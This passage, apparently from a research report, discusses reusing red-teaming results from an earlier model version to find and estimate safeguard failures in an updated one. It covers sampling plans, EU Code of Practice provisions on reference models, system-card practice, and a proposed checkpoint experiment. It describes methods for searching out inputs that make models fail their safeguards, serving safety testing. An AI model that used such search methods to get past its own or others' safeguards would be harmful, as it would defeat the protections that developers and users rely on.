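Weak attacks or a lenient judge can also produce an empty result. To check for this, a developer could run the same search on a version of the model without safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" version Anthropic keeps during training. If the search finds little even there, the attacks or the judge are probably the problem. This check wouldn't show whether the old surrogate directed the search to the right inputs, because a model without safeguards should fail on many kinds of input.

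### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A team that wants to estimate a failure rate can use the old surrogate without first checking whether its predictions are accurate. The team groups the inputs that users are likely to send by predicted risk, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's failure rate by how common the group is in use. As with importance weighting, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are useless. The team still has to decide how unevenly to divide its queries among the groups.

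Suppose the old surrogate puts 5% of inputs in a high-risk group. On the new version, 20% of that group and 0.1% of the other inputs cause failures, for an overall failure rate of about 1.1%. If the team samples each group in proportion to its size, it needs 17% fewer queries than random sampling for the same precision. If it draws 40% of its queries from the high-risk group, it needs 77% fewer than random sampling.

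The second plan needs more queries than random sampling if the update has reversed the pattern. For example, if 0.1% of the supposedly high-risk group fails and 1.15% of the other inputs do, the 40% allocation needs 58% more. Proportional sampling still does about as well as random sampling in that case, so it is the safer choice when the pilot is inconclusive.

Uesato and colleagues offer a way to adjust this gradually. Their sampling rule weights each input's usual frequency by its predicted chance of failure raised to a power, $\alpha$. They normally set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the square root, and setting it to 0 amounts to random sampling. They suggest a smaller $\alpha$ if the predictor may underestimate the chance of failure, which is the likely error when an update creates new failures.

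The 25 failures re-sent in the pilot can represent the old failures as a group, but such failures may account for a tiny share of use. Averaging the results for these 25 with the results for the random inputs would give a meaningless rate.

### What developers and regulators accept from an earlier model

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, calls for a full risk assessment before release but doesn't require developers to repeat parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". If a developer deliberately changes a released model in a way that materially undermines the case for its safety, it has to complete a new assessment before making the change available. The Code's examples of changes that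 can do this include further training and access to new tools.

The Code also has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison covers one kind of risk at a time, such as cyberattacks. The reference model must either predate the chapter or have passed a full assessment that the developer reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies under three conditions:

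- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible errors and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in the safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The online text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* adds that the benchmarks must measure both general and risk-specific abilities. Both texts require the developer to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

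If a model qualifies for a risk, the developer can skip independent external evaluation of that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The developer still has to carry out its own assessment. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

We can infer little about $\rho$ from the fact that a model meets these conditions. The benchmarks measure what a model can do, and two models with equal scores can fail on different inputs. A new model could therefore qualify as similarly safe even if the old surrogate is useless for finding its failures.

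The Code also requires developers to include open-ended testing aimed at unexpected behaviour, which a search confined to old weak spots would not provide. Developers must give evaluation teams past results where appropriate, and these could include the records that a surrogate needs. But they must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluators' permission, so the outside team that ran a campaign may be the only one able to reuse its data.

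Recent system cards show developers drawing on assessments of earlier models while still testing the new one. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. When a model doesn't push the frontier of capability, Anthropic may skip expensive work that it thinks is unlikely to change the assessment, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It still ran new tests of Opus 5's safeguards and resistance to prompt injection.

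The old surrogate may be unsuitable even if the new version is less capable than an existing model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier but had a higher, though still very low, alignment risk than previous Sonnet models. An old assessment can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to the update. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low because disclosures about incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

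The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the evaluation approach and known limitations.

No provision of the Code treats a surrogate's predictions as evidence about a new model. A team can use the predictions to decide what to test, but a claim about the new version should be based on that version's own answers.

### An experiment that would test the procedure

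A decisive experiment would compare the procedure with simpler methods on several consecutive checkpoints of one model. A small open model would be enough. Researchers would red-team the first checkpoint, train the next one on the failures they found, and repeat. Some updates should instead add abilities or change the standing instructions, so that the series covers several kinds of change. The researchers would know which failures went into safety training, which developers rarely document for public releases.

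The researchers would choose a pool of 10,000 inputs in advance and send every input to every checkpoint, with the temperature set to zero to limit random variation. Seven checkpoints would produce 70,000 answers, which would cost about $980 to judge at $0.014 each. They would then have the complete failure map of each version, including the true $\rho$ and every new failure. They could also simulate a search by looking up each score in the table, and so run every method hundreds of times without querying the models again.

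A fixed pool leaves out attacks that rewrite prompts as they go, such as the editing version of Bayesian red teaming. A smaller live experiment could test those attacks.

Every method would get the same query budget, including the pilot. One comparison could allow 1,000 queries, and another could allow 100 to represent tests of agents. The researchers would compare full transfer, transfer of kernel settings only, and the whole procedure with three baselines: a target-only search, replay of the known failures, and random sampling. The target-only search is the most important baseline, because a method can easily beat random sampling without gaining anything from the old data.

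The main result would be the number of queries each method needs to find a given number of different failures. The researchers should separately count failures that are new since the previous version, and measure each method's error in estimating the failure rate. They should also record how often the procedure chose the option that turned out best. That frequency and the numbers of queries saved and wasted would replace the invented numbers in the break-even calculation.

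The researchers need to settle the definition of failure before the first search. Mitra recommends reporting both the rate of harmful answers and the rate of non-refusals, and stating which one is the attack success rate. A second judge should confirm the failures without knowing which version or method produced them, so that a method gets no credit for exploiting the first judge's mistakes.

Hundreds of simulated searches on one update would show only how the methods perform on that update. If the procedure and the target-only search were equally good, one of them would win on all of five updates about 6% of the time, and on all of six updates about 3% of the time. A significant result at the usual 5% level therefore needs at least six updates, which requires seven checkpoints. Because successive checkpoints share a history, the researchers should repeat the series with a second model family.

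The number of new failures found could change the decision. If the procedure reached its total faster than the target-only search but missed most of the new failures, it would be useful for checking repairs, although a team would still need a fresh search before release.
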